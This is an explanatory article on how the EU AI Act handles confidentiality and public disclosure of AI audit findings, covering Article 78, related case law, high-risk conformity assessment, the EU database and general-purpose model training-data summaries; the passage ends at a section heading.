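# Confidentiality and public disclosure of AI audit findings under the EU AI Act

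## What Article 78 keeps confidential, and its limits

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a small number of practices and sets requirements for AI systems in uses it treats as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also places separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, the large models that other firms build into their own products. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system or model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, have fewer duties. According to the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the law applies to providers established outside the Union and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

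Providers have to show that they comply by producing documents such as test results, risk assessments, and descriptions of data and design. Several bodies may read these documents. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that enforce the Act for AI systems. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a state has designated to check certain high-risk systems before sale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, since amendments took effect in July 2026, some AI systems.

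A finding about a system or model can reach three audiences. Authorities see the most, and Article 78 controls what they may pass on to anyone else. Business customers receive what they need to use the product lawfully. The public receives the least, mainly entries in an EU database of high-risk systems and short summaries of the data used to train general-purpose models. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the arrangement for general-purpose models as tiered, with sensitive detail going to narrow audiences under confidentiality and information essential to public accountability going to everyone.

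### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the EU AI Act's *Article 78* binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and any other person or company involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert whom a regulator hires. They must respect the confidentiality of whatever they obtain in their work, so as to protect five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
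- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Much of the public argument is about trade secrets, but a regulator can also withhold a finding because publishing it would undermine an investigation, even if the company has no commercial objection.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk and exercising their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion protects companies against leaks, but it also makes later scrutiny harder because an authority cannot provide a file it no longer holds.

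Article 78(3) covers information that authorities exchange in confidence about biometric, law enforcement and border or asylum systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If disclosure would endanger security interests, the authority must first consult the national authority that supplied the information and the deployer, though neither has a veto under the text. The exchange excludes sensitive operational data. Where a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of such a system, the technical documentation (the file on design, data, testing and risks) remains on its premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

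Under paragraph 4, these confidentiality rules do not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and they do not affect duties to provide information under criminal law. A regulator can therefore still warn people about a dangerous system. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

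Most of Article 78 comes from Article 70 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal. That draft contained the protection for trade secrets and source code, the consultation rule and the security-clearance rule for police and migration files. It bound national authorities and notified bodies. During the negotiations, the legislators extended the duty to the Commission and "any other natural or legal person". They also limited what authorities may request and added duties to secure and delete data. Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, as Article 113 provides. At least one widely used online edition gives the date as 2 August 2026, which is the Act's general start date.

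The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 falls on those who receive information. It does not stop a provider from publishing its own test results or excuse it from publishing what the Act requires. Margoni and King call confidentiality under the Act "reactive" because it restricts what authorities pass on but leaves the provider's own duty to disclose intact. A company cannot rely on Article 78 alone to justify leaving something out of a mandatory public document.

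### What counts as a trade secret

The definition of a trade secret comes from Directive (EU) 2016/943, the Trade Secrets Directive, which sets three requirements. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such material do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

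Source code and the detailed method for choosing training data can meet this test fairly easily. An unfavourable audit finding is a harder case. Suppose an audit shows that a hiring system rejects qualified older applicants. Keeping the result secret may be worth money to the provider, because customers would leave if they knew, but it is debatable whether the Directive protects that kind of value. The provider might instead rely on the other phrase in Article 78, "confidential business information", which the Act does not define. Margoni and King want authorities to read that phrase no more broadly than the Directive's test. They warn that providers could otherwise apply it to any dataset or working method they liked.

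Article 78 protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Directive. Article 5 lists four cases: exercising freedom of expression and information, including by the media; revealing misconduct or illegal activity while acting in the general public interest; disclosure by workers to their representatives where the representatives need it for their work; and protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. Article 3(2) of the Directive also makes disclosure lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it.

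In the Directive, these exceptions are defences and give nobody a right to receive a document. A court must reject a company's claim against, for example, a journalist who falls within one of them. In Article 78, the carve-out applies only to the trade-secret ground, so a regulator could accept that an exception applies and still refuse to publish in order to protect an investigation. Article 78 also does not specify who decides whether an exception applies.

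### Asking for a document

The law that a citizen or journalist can use to request a finding depends on who holds the document. National freedom-of-information laws govern requests to national regulators and vary by country. They may not cover notified bodies, which are often private companies. Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 covers documents held by the Commission, including the AI Office, and allows any EU citizen or resident to request them without giving a reason. If the institution refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

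Article 4(2) of that regulation requires the institution to refuse access where disclosure would undermine a person's or company's commercial interests, or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. If only parts of a document fall under an exception, the institution must release the rest. Article 78 requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and Regulation 1049/2001 is Union law, so the Commission must apply the access rules and cannot refuse a request merely by citing Article 78. But the interests protected by Article 78 and the access rules overlap so much that the Commission will often refuse anyway.

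The exception for investigations may be harder to overcome. In some fields the EU courts accept a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. That presumption was among the issues in *ClientEarth AISBL v European Commission* (2024), a Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) case about documents on fisheries control in France and Denmark that the Commission had partly withheld. If the courts extended such a presumption to AI Act investigations, an applicant would have to rebut it before arguing about a particular finding.

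The closest precedent for a dispute over AI is *Breyer v REA*. In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist, asked for documents on iBorderCtrl, a research project with 4.5 million euros of EU funding. The project tested software meant to detect lies by analysing travellers' facial expressions as they answered questions before entering the EU. According to *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that supported Breyer's case, the EU's Research Executive Agency (REA) released one document in full and another in part. It refused many others to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved.

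Breyer sued and won in part. In December 2021 the General Court found that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents on the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out. The scope of the ruling bears directly on audit findings. According to Breyer, it allowed the public to read passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. Information about the iBorderCtrl system's own legality, false-positive rate, risk of discrimination and measures against that risk was still withheld to protect commercial interests.

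On appeal (C-135/22 P), Breyer no longer disputed that the commercial exception covered these documents and argued only that the public interest overrode it. The CJEU dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. *Breyer Case*, by the Brussels law firm De Bandt, summarises the court's reasoning, which was more favourable to openness than the result. The judges held that public funding can create a genuine public interest in access, but that such a general ground does not prevail by itself. They also found two errors in the General Court's judgment. The General Court had treated the right of EU institutions and member states to see certain information in confidence as satisfying the public's interest, although the two kinds of access have different beneficiaries and purposes. It had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, although that duty creates no presumption that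 they comply. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had made both points only for completeness.

Both corrections would help an applicant under the AI Act. The Commission could not easily answer a request by saying that the AI Office has already read the file, or that the law requires the provider to act properly. In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, the claimant, Patrick Breyer, also concludes from the judgment that only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project may count as trade secrets, and that its results do not automatically count. However, an applicant would still have to show a specific and pressing need for the document, and most commercial AI systems lack the public funding on which Breyer could rely. iBorderCtrl was a research project, and the courts gave weight to the fact that the public would learn its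 results later. That argument against disclosure is weaker for a system that already decides who gets a loan.

Two other disclosure cases had opposite outcomes. IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) reports that the public-interest override succeeded in March 2024, when the CJEU held that the Commission should have released harmonised toy-safety standards because they form part of EU law, and people must be able to read the law. A test report on one company's product is not part of EU law. A vaccine case looks more like the AI Act, since it concerned technical data that a company had given to a product regulator, the European Medicines Agency. Chambers' *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request* reports that the General Court put the manufacturer's commercial interests first. The article calls this outcome rare in such disputes, and an appeal followed.

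### Who decides that something is secret

Access law helps once an institution holds a document. An earlier problem arises when a company declares information secret and nobody checks the claim. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more. The score it had already disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, although the profiling behind the refusal had evidently produced the opposite result.

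The CJEU held that a company which believes the requested information contains trade secrets must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the individual may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires these rights to be balanced case by case and national law cannot fix the result in advance. The CJEU did not order companies to publish algorithms, and it observed that a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation.

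A similar approach exists in public procurement. In *Antea Polska* (C-54/21), decided by the CJEU on 17 November 2022, a losing bidder for a Polish water authority's contract wanted to see information from its competitors' bids. According to Margoni and King, the judgment means that a contracting authority may not simply accept a bidder's claim of secrecy. It must require the bidder to substantiate the claim, assess it, and disclose the essential content in neutral form where it can. Sanchez-Graells points out in *New CJEU case law against excessive disclosure* that the judgment also limits the systematic release of commercially valuable information, such as the identity of a bidder's experts and subcontractors. The CJEU rejected a Polish rule under which trade secrets were the only exception to disclosure, which makes it harder to argue that "confidential business information" in Article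 78 should cover only trade secrets.

From these cases Margoni and King build a general proposal they call authority-mediated trade secrecy. A provider that wants to withhold information from a disclosure would have to show that it meets the Directive's test and that secrecy is necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would decide each claim and give reasons, and a court could review the decision. Even if the claim succeeded, the provider would still have to publish an intelligible general account. Margoni and King also propose a public register of anonymised decisions, so that companies could see which claims fail. They present all this partly as a reading of existing law and partly as a reform, a distinction that matters because the Act contains no such procedure.

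The parallel with the data-protection ruling is strongest where the AI Act itself requires publication, as it does for the training-data summary. The recitals connect that summary to the rights of copyright holders and others, much as the GDPR connects access to the right to contest a decision. The duty to publish would mean little if companies could define their own exemptions.

The parallel is much weaker for findings that the Act sends only to regulators. CK had a personal right to information, and the balancing began from that right. Article 78 gives the public no comparable right, so an authority that reviewed a secrecy claim and rejected it would still have no duty to publish. The ruling against the Austrian provision also does not apply directly, because it limited what a member state may do to an EU right, whereas Article 78 is itself EU legislation. The procedural lesson carries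 over best, which is that a regulator that has to decide on disclosure, whether under Regulation 1049/2001 or because it wants to issue a warning, should examine the secrecy claim for itself.

### The dispute over the rule

Critics objected to the confidentiality article while the Act was still a draft. They pointed out that regulators depend heavily on providers to report problems, and that many lack the staff to look for problems themselves. In other fields, journalists, researchers and campaign groups often expose problems, but confidentiality keeps regulators from giving them, or parliaments, the material they would need. The critics' example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring algorithm disproportionately flagged families with a migration background and officials could not explain its decisions. The final Act partly addresses the objection by letting anyone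 complain to a market surveillance authority, but a person who suspects discrimination will still struggle to write a convincing complaint without access to the test results.

*Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post by the Maltese lawyer Gauci on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, makes the sharper criticism that Article 78 lets companies obstruct the regulators themselves. Its reading of the Article is shaky. It quotes a clause under which confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear in the Article. It also treats "strictly necessary" as the threshold for disclosing information, but in paragraph 2 the phrase limits what authorities may request from companies, not what they may release. Article 78 also gives providers no right to withhold documents from a regulator, and other articles of the Act entitle market surveillance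 authorities to technical documentation and, under stricter conditions, source code.

The post's argument about procedure is stronger. Gauci notes that the Act sets no process for settling confidentiality disputes, and proposes a 30-day limit for companies to substantiate their claims and secure facilities where experts could examine systems. A provider could delay a small authority by months by contesting whether a request is necessary. Gauci also accepts that publication carries risks such as reverse engineering and harm to a company's competitive position, and therefore asks mainly for regulators to have better confidential access.

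The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives the legislators' reason for confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among national and EU authorities. A regulator in one country will hesitate to share a file if a colleague elsewhere might release it. Defenders of confidentiality usually make a broader case that also covers companies. They argue that a provider that expects its internal test results to appear in a newspaper will write them cautiously, send the minimum and take legal advice before answering questions, while one that trusts the regulator will volunteer problems early.

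That argument is plausible, and it is strongest for information that no law requires a company to produce, such as early doubts about a model or a near miss that caused no harm. It is weaker for documents that the Act already requires, because an authority can demand those and penalise a provider that supplies misleading ones. It is also a better reason to keep raw material confidential than to withhold conclusions. A regulator could keep a provider's code, data and internal correspondence secret and still publish a short statement that the system failed a test for discrimination. Some companies would still become more guarded, but how many is an empirical question that can't be answered from the text of Article 78.

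## High-risk systems: who can read the conformity assessment

Suppose a software company develops a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and plans to sell it to a supermarket chain and a city council. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so before selling the tool the company must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets the Act's requirements. In its own tests, the company finds that the tool scores applicants over 50 lower than equally qualified younger ones. Whether anyone outside the company learns of this depends largely on which document records it.

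These duties have not started yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities. If the company puts its tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The supermarket could therefore spend years using a tool that nobody has assessed under the Act.

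### The two routes of Article 43

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance through internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and data handling) meets the Act's requirements. It also compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Nobody outside the company takes part, and Annex VI does not require a separate assessment report. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system.

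This route is compulsory for AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised) or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in a regulated product follows that product's procedure, which usually involves a notified body, although some product laws let manufacturers who apply harmonised standards do without one.

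The legislators relied on self-assessment because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the different risks of systems such as hiring tools (recital 125, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, 2024). They limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal control has worked. That will be hard to judge because the evidence will stay in company files unless an authority asks for it.

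A notified body's assessment is much more thorough. The body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, can demand more tests or run its own, and can get full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model and its parameters. It gives the provider a reasoned decision and, if the system passes, a certificate. It then audits the provider periodically and gives the provider an audit report.

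If the system fails, the notified body explains why to the provider and reports the refusal to the other notified bodies and to the national authority that supervises notified bodies. The Act does not require anyone to tell the public. A biometric system could fail its first assessment, pass after changes and reach the market with only the successful result made public.

### Who may read each document

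| Document | Does the CV tool have one? | Authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Yes | On reasoned request | No |
| Notified body's decision and audit reports | No | On request | No |
| Certificate | No | On request | In the EU database for biometric systems, except in policing, migration and border control |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | On request | In the EU database, with the same exception |
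| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | In the EU database, with the same exception |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | From the council, not the supermarket | The deployer reports the results | Summary only, and only from public bodies |

The age result belongs in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the company's metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff, and the tool's accuracy for specific groups of people. It also covers where the training data came from, how the company selected and labelled them, and its design trade-offs. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The company must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years but does not have to send it to them, and its customers have no general right to see it.

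A business that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one is entitled to more information about it than an ordinary customer. If a recruitment agency adapted a general office assistant to rank applicants, the agency would become the provider. The original developer would then have to give the agency sufficient technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, subject to trade-secret protection. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

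The instructions for use are the most informative document the public can read. They must state the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, describe foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", give its performance for specific groups. A careful company would disclose the age gap here, but a less careful one might decide that a breakdown was not appropriate and report only overall accuracy. Readers of the instructions would then have no way of knowing that the company had a breakdown. The declaration of conformity is even less informative. It identifies the system, the provider and any standards applied, and states that the system complies, but contains no test results.

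The deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete one before first using the system. The council therefore has to describe whom the tool may harm, how staff will oversee it and what applicants can do if something goes wrong, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. The supermarket doesn't have to do any of this. The council's assessment also depends on the provider's instructions, so if those omit the age gap, the council may well miss it too.

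Employers must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, and must inform existing staff and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. None of these rules entitles applicants to see the company's test results.

### What regulators can demand

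*Article 74* (European Commission) requires providers to give a market surveillance authority full access, including remotely, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as needed for its work. With the test data and access to the tool, an authority could repeat the age comparison itself. The result would be better evidence than the company's summary, since the choice of test group or metric can hide a difference.

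Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. It must also have already exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This restriction probably matters little for the CV tool. The age bias would most likely come from the training data or the model's learned parameters, and reading the code may reveal less than running the tool on matched applications.

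Article 78's confidentiality rules cover whatever the authority obtains. A more practical limit is that no authority is required to examine the assessment. Under internal control, the company doesn't submit it to a regulator, so an authority would have to single out the company from many others, perhaps because someone has complained.

### The public database and its closed section

*Article 71* of the AI Act requires the Commission to run an EU database whose public part is free to consult, easy to navigate and machine-readable. *Annex VIII* lists what providers enter. For the CV tool, the entry would give the company's contact details, the product's name and purpose, a "basic and concise" description of its input data and logic, and the countries where it is available. It would also show whether the company has withdrawn or recalled the tool, and include the declaration of conformity and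 the instructions.

Public bodies must also register their use of a system, with summaries of their fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection assessment. Private deployers do not register, so a journalist could learn from the database that the council uses the tool, but not that the supermarket does. Banks and insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights, but they do not publish a summary either. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers, and AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product does not appear in this database.

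High-risk AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border management, including biometric systems used in those areas, go into a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and the national authorities supervising such systems can read. This section also holds less information than the public one. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, providers enter their details, the system's name and purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. They leave out the description of its logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Police and migration authorities do not enter summaries of their impact assessments. A regulator with access to the closed section would have to request those documents separately.

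The database is probably not fully operational. The Commission has a site with a *Frequently Asked Questions* page that explains who must register and which documents they need, but the page gives no launch date, and the site's address begins with "poc", a common abbreviation for "proof of concept". The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the articles on registration and the database, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Companies have little to register until the classification rules apply.

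### How the 2023 negotiations shaped the register

The Commission's 2021 draft required providers of Annex III systems, but not the organisations using them, to register publicly. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed that public authorities should register too, but exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. Parliament's position of June 2023 had no such exemption and extended the duty to the largest online platforms, the "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Civil-society groups wanted police and migration uses in the public register. The compromise was to register those uses in the closed section.

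Industry groups were more concerned with which systems counted as high-risk. They argued that the Commission's list would cover harmless tools, and supported a filter to exempt them. Parliament accepted a filter on the condition that providers notify the national authority before using it, and the authority would have three months to object. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil-society groups asked the legislators to drop the filter because it let companies decide whether the main duties applied to them. The final Act kept the filter but replaced the notification with an entry in the public database, so nobody has to approve the provider's decision in advance.

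### Providers who exempt themselves

Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions. These include performing only a narrow procedural task and only preparing for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard format could reasonably qualify. The ranking tool should not, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling. But the provider makes the first decision, and it could market a ranking tool as only preparing for a recruiter's judgement.

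In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the registration of these self-exempted systems. Eight individuals and 52 organisations, including consumer groups, digital-rights groups and Norway's equality ombud, objected in epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*. They argued that authorities would lose track of how many companies had exempted themselves, and would not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also said that honest providers would face competitors who had quietly avoided the costs of compliance, and that people affected by a system could hardly challenge an exemption they did not know existed.

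The letter also quotes the Commission's own estimate that registration should take no more than 2.5 working hours on average, and that abolishing it would save about 100 euros per company. Such a small saving makes the cost argument very weak. The Commission also argued that systems that pose no significant risk should not carry the administrative duties of those that do. But this assumes that the provider has classified its system correctly, and the public entry was meant to let others question that classification.

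In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, forty organisations acknowledged that Parliament and the Council had both restored the registration duty during the negotiations, but complained that both had still cut information that companies had readily available. The final Omnibus made those cuts by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* still shows the original wording. Point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" on which the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available.

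Providers must still name the condition in Article 6(3) on which they rely. The public entry for the CV tool might state that it performs a preparatory task, without explaining why the company thinks so. The provider still has to write down its full reasoning before sale and hand it over if a national authority asks. Deleting point 7 therefore saves little more than the time needed to shorten an existing document, and it removes the part an outsider would most need to dispute the claim. Deleting point 9 undermines the country comparison that the first letter called for, because the provider's address does not show where it sells the system.

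Recital 22, as published in the Official Journal, justifies the result as a better balance but also calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The shortened entry still shows an equality group that a hiring product has claimed an exemption. The group can then complain to the regulator, which can demand the reasoning.

### Equality bodies and published decisions

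Article 77 gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights their own right to request documentation. Before the Omnibus, they could request it directly from providers and deployers but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the new version, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must "without undue delay" give the body access to what it needs for its mandate, obtaining documents from the company where necessary.

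The forty organisations objected that this weakened the independence of rights bodies. This is a real risk because an equality body investigating the CV tool would now depend on another office's staff and priorities, and the Act sets no fixed deadline. But the change also has advantages, since the wording now covers "information" as well as documentation, and a small equality body no longer has to pursue a reluctant company itself. Rights bodies also keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so an equality body with strong national powers may barely notice the change, while one that relied on the AI Act alone has lost its direct access. Article 78 still governs what either body may pass on.

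The Omnibus also requires the AI Office, under Article 75d(4), to publish its decisions on non-compliance and fines, and those that make a company's promises to improve legally binding. The publication must name the parties and give the main content of the decision, while taking account of confidential information. If the AI Office found that the CV tool discriminated by age, the public would learn at least the finding and the company's name. The same provisions cover decisions to close a case without finding a breach, so the AI Office apparently has to publish those as well.

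This duty covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would supervise a ranking tool built into LinkedIn, while a national authority would supervise the same kind of tool from an independent software company. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, national authorities must publish whatever they consider relevant to protecting end users, which leaves them much more discretion. An applicant's chance of reading about discrimination they suffered could therefore depend heavily on which authority supervises the tool.

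### Two proposals for access to the files

A proposal in the *European Journal of Law and Technology* would give the public access on request, as in medicines regulation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) releases documents from companies' applications after removing commercially confidential information. In January 2020 the CJEU held in *PTC Therapeutics* that there is no general presumption of confidentiality for clinical study reports, so a company must show specifically how disclosure would harm it. The EMA also publishes its own assessment reports without waiting for a request, and it publishes refusals. A similar system for AI could give researchers the signed test reports while protecting the code and the exact model design.

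The main difficulty is that no authority routinely holds the file on the CV tool, whereas the EMA has a medicine's file because the company must apply to it before selling the medicine through the EU-wide procedure. An access right would need either a duty to deposit the documentation with a regulator or a right to request it from the company itself. Either would be a much larger change to the Act. Drug companies also have data exclusivity, which for a set period stops competitors from using their trial results to get a rival product approved. AI companies have no equivalent, so disclosure could do them more commercial harm. A software company may also update its tool several times while a request is pending, so the released report might describe a version no longer in use.

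The alternative is to accept that the public will not see the files and make sure that competent authorities do. Kasia Söderlund's *High-Risk AI Transparency?* (2025) examines this approach as "qualified transparency", meaning confidential disclosure to expert oversight bodies. It argues that the Act effectively adopts the approach by giving these bodies broad access, and that this may reduce the problem of secret AI systems, although challenges remain. Qualified transparency protects trade secrets, and a regulator with the test data can investigate the age gap more thoroughly than a journalist with a redacted report.

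But qualified transparency works only if an authority opens a system's file. Under internal control, that will often depend on a complaint from people who have seen only the instructions and a short database entry. Qualified transparency would be more convincing if national authorities regularly checked a random sample of self-assessments and published the results with company secrets removed, but the Act does not require this.

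## General-purpose models: regulator documentation and the public training-data summary

The CV tool probably runs on a model that the company selling it did not train. Many such products use a general-purpose model from a firm like OpenAI, Google or Mistral, and the age gap may come from training data that the tool company has never seen. Article 53 of the Act sets out what the model's provider must disclose and to whom. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

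### Four duties, three audiences

Article 53(1) requires the provider to keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information in Annex XII, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the Annex XI and XII duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

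| Fact about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Companies building on it (Annex XII) | Public (training-data summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Type, origin and amount; how the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data; checks for bias | Type, origin and filtering methods | Names of large public datasets and the largest scraped domains; general descriptions of the rest |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
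| Computing power and training time | Yes | No | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No | No |
| Test results | Yes, in more detail for models with systemic risk | Not listed | No |

The Act does not require providers to publish their copyright policy, which mainly concerns opt-outs. Under a 2019 EU directive, anyone may copy, for text and data mining, works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. The policy must explain how the provider detects and respects these opt-outs, and part of that explanation appears in the public training-data summary.

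The confidentiality rules of Article 78 apply, through Article 53(7), to everything that recipients obtain under Article 53. Article 53(1)(b) limits what a provider must tell its business customers by making that information subject to trade-secret protection. Margoni and King read Article 53(7) as imposing this limit, but Article 53(7), like Article 78, binds only the recipients and does not allow a provider to leave a field in the public summary blank.

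### What the tool company still lacks

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist for a recruitment tool built on another firm's model. They conclude that the tool's provider has difficulty getting the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, both before and after the tool goes on sale. Employers then struggle to oversee the tool, and applicants bear the consequences.

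The study examines one hypothetical system with one bank, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the table above makes the finding plausible. The tool company is fully responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, yet Annex XII does not entitle it to the model's test results or to an explanation of how the provider selected the data. The company can measure the age gap by running matched CVs through the tool, but it may be unable to tell whether the gap comes from the model or from what the company added.

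Other provisions help somewhat. Article 53(1)(b) also requires model providers to give customers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A large bank can negotiate such an agreement, but a start-up that accepts a model provider's standard terms online has little leverage. A start-up that builds on an open model instead may have no right to the Annex XII information, though it can test the model's parameters directly.

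### From copyrighted works to all training content

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its June 2023 position required providers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. This would have been hard to apply because copyright arises without registration and covers most text on the web, so a provider would have had to determine the legal status of billions of items. The final Act avoids this problem by covering all training content, protected or not, and by having the AI Office write a template for the summary.

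Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The recital suggests, for example, listing the main data collections and giving a narrative explanation of other sources. This left much open to dispute when the AI Office began drafting the template in 2024.

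Developers had been disclosing less. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not describe how the company had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. During negotiations over the Act, Mistral's chief executive argued that it should regulate applications rather than models.

Rightsholders wanted to know which works a provider had used. CSPLA (2024), a report by the council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright, argued that the Act allowed the template to require a list of the content used, and that naming the main sources was not enough. Civil-society groups had wider aims. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* pointed out that privacy watchdogs also need to know whether training data contains personal information.

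In March 2025, a broad coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the third draft of the Code of Practice, which includes a copyright chapter. They said they would rather have no code than that one, because it gave them no meaningful help in enforcing their rights. The same complaint applies to a public training-data summary that does not let rightsholders find out whether a provider used their work.

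### The template, field by field

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary took effect. The template covers every stage of training, from initial training on web data to later fine-tuning. It does not require providers to disclose documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

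The first part of the public summary identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of training data as one of three ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, a ten-thousandfold span, and more than 10 trillion. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, GPT-5.5 falls in the top range along with a model of only 3 billion parameters. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the AI Office adopted the group's categories of data sources but replaced the exact figures the group had proposed with these ranges.

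The second part deals with the sources:

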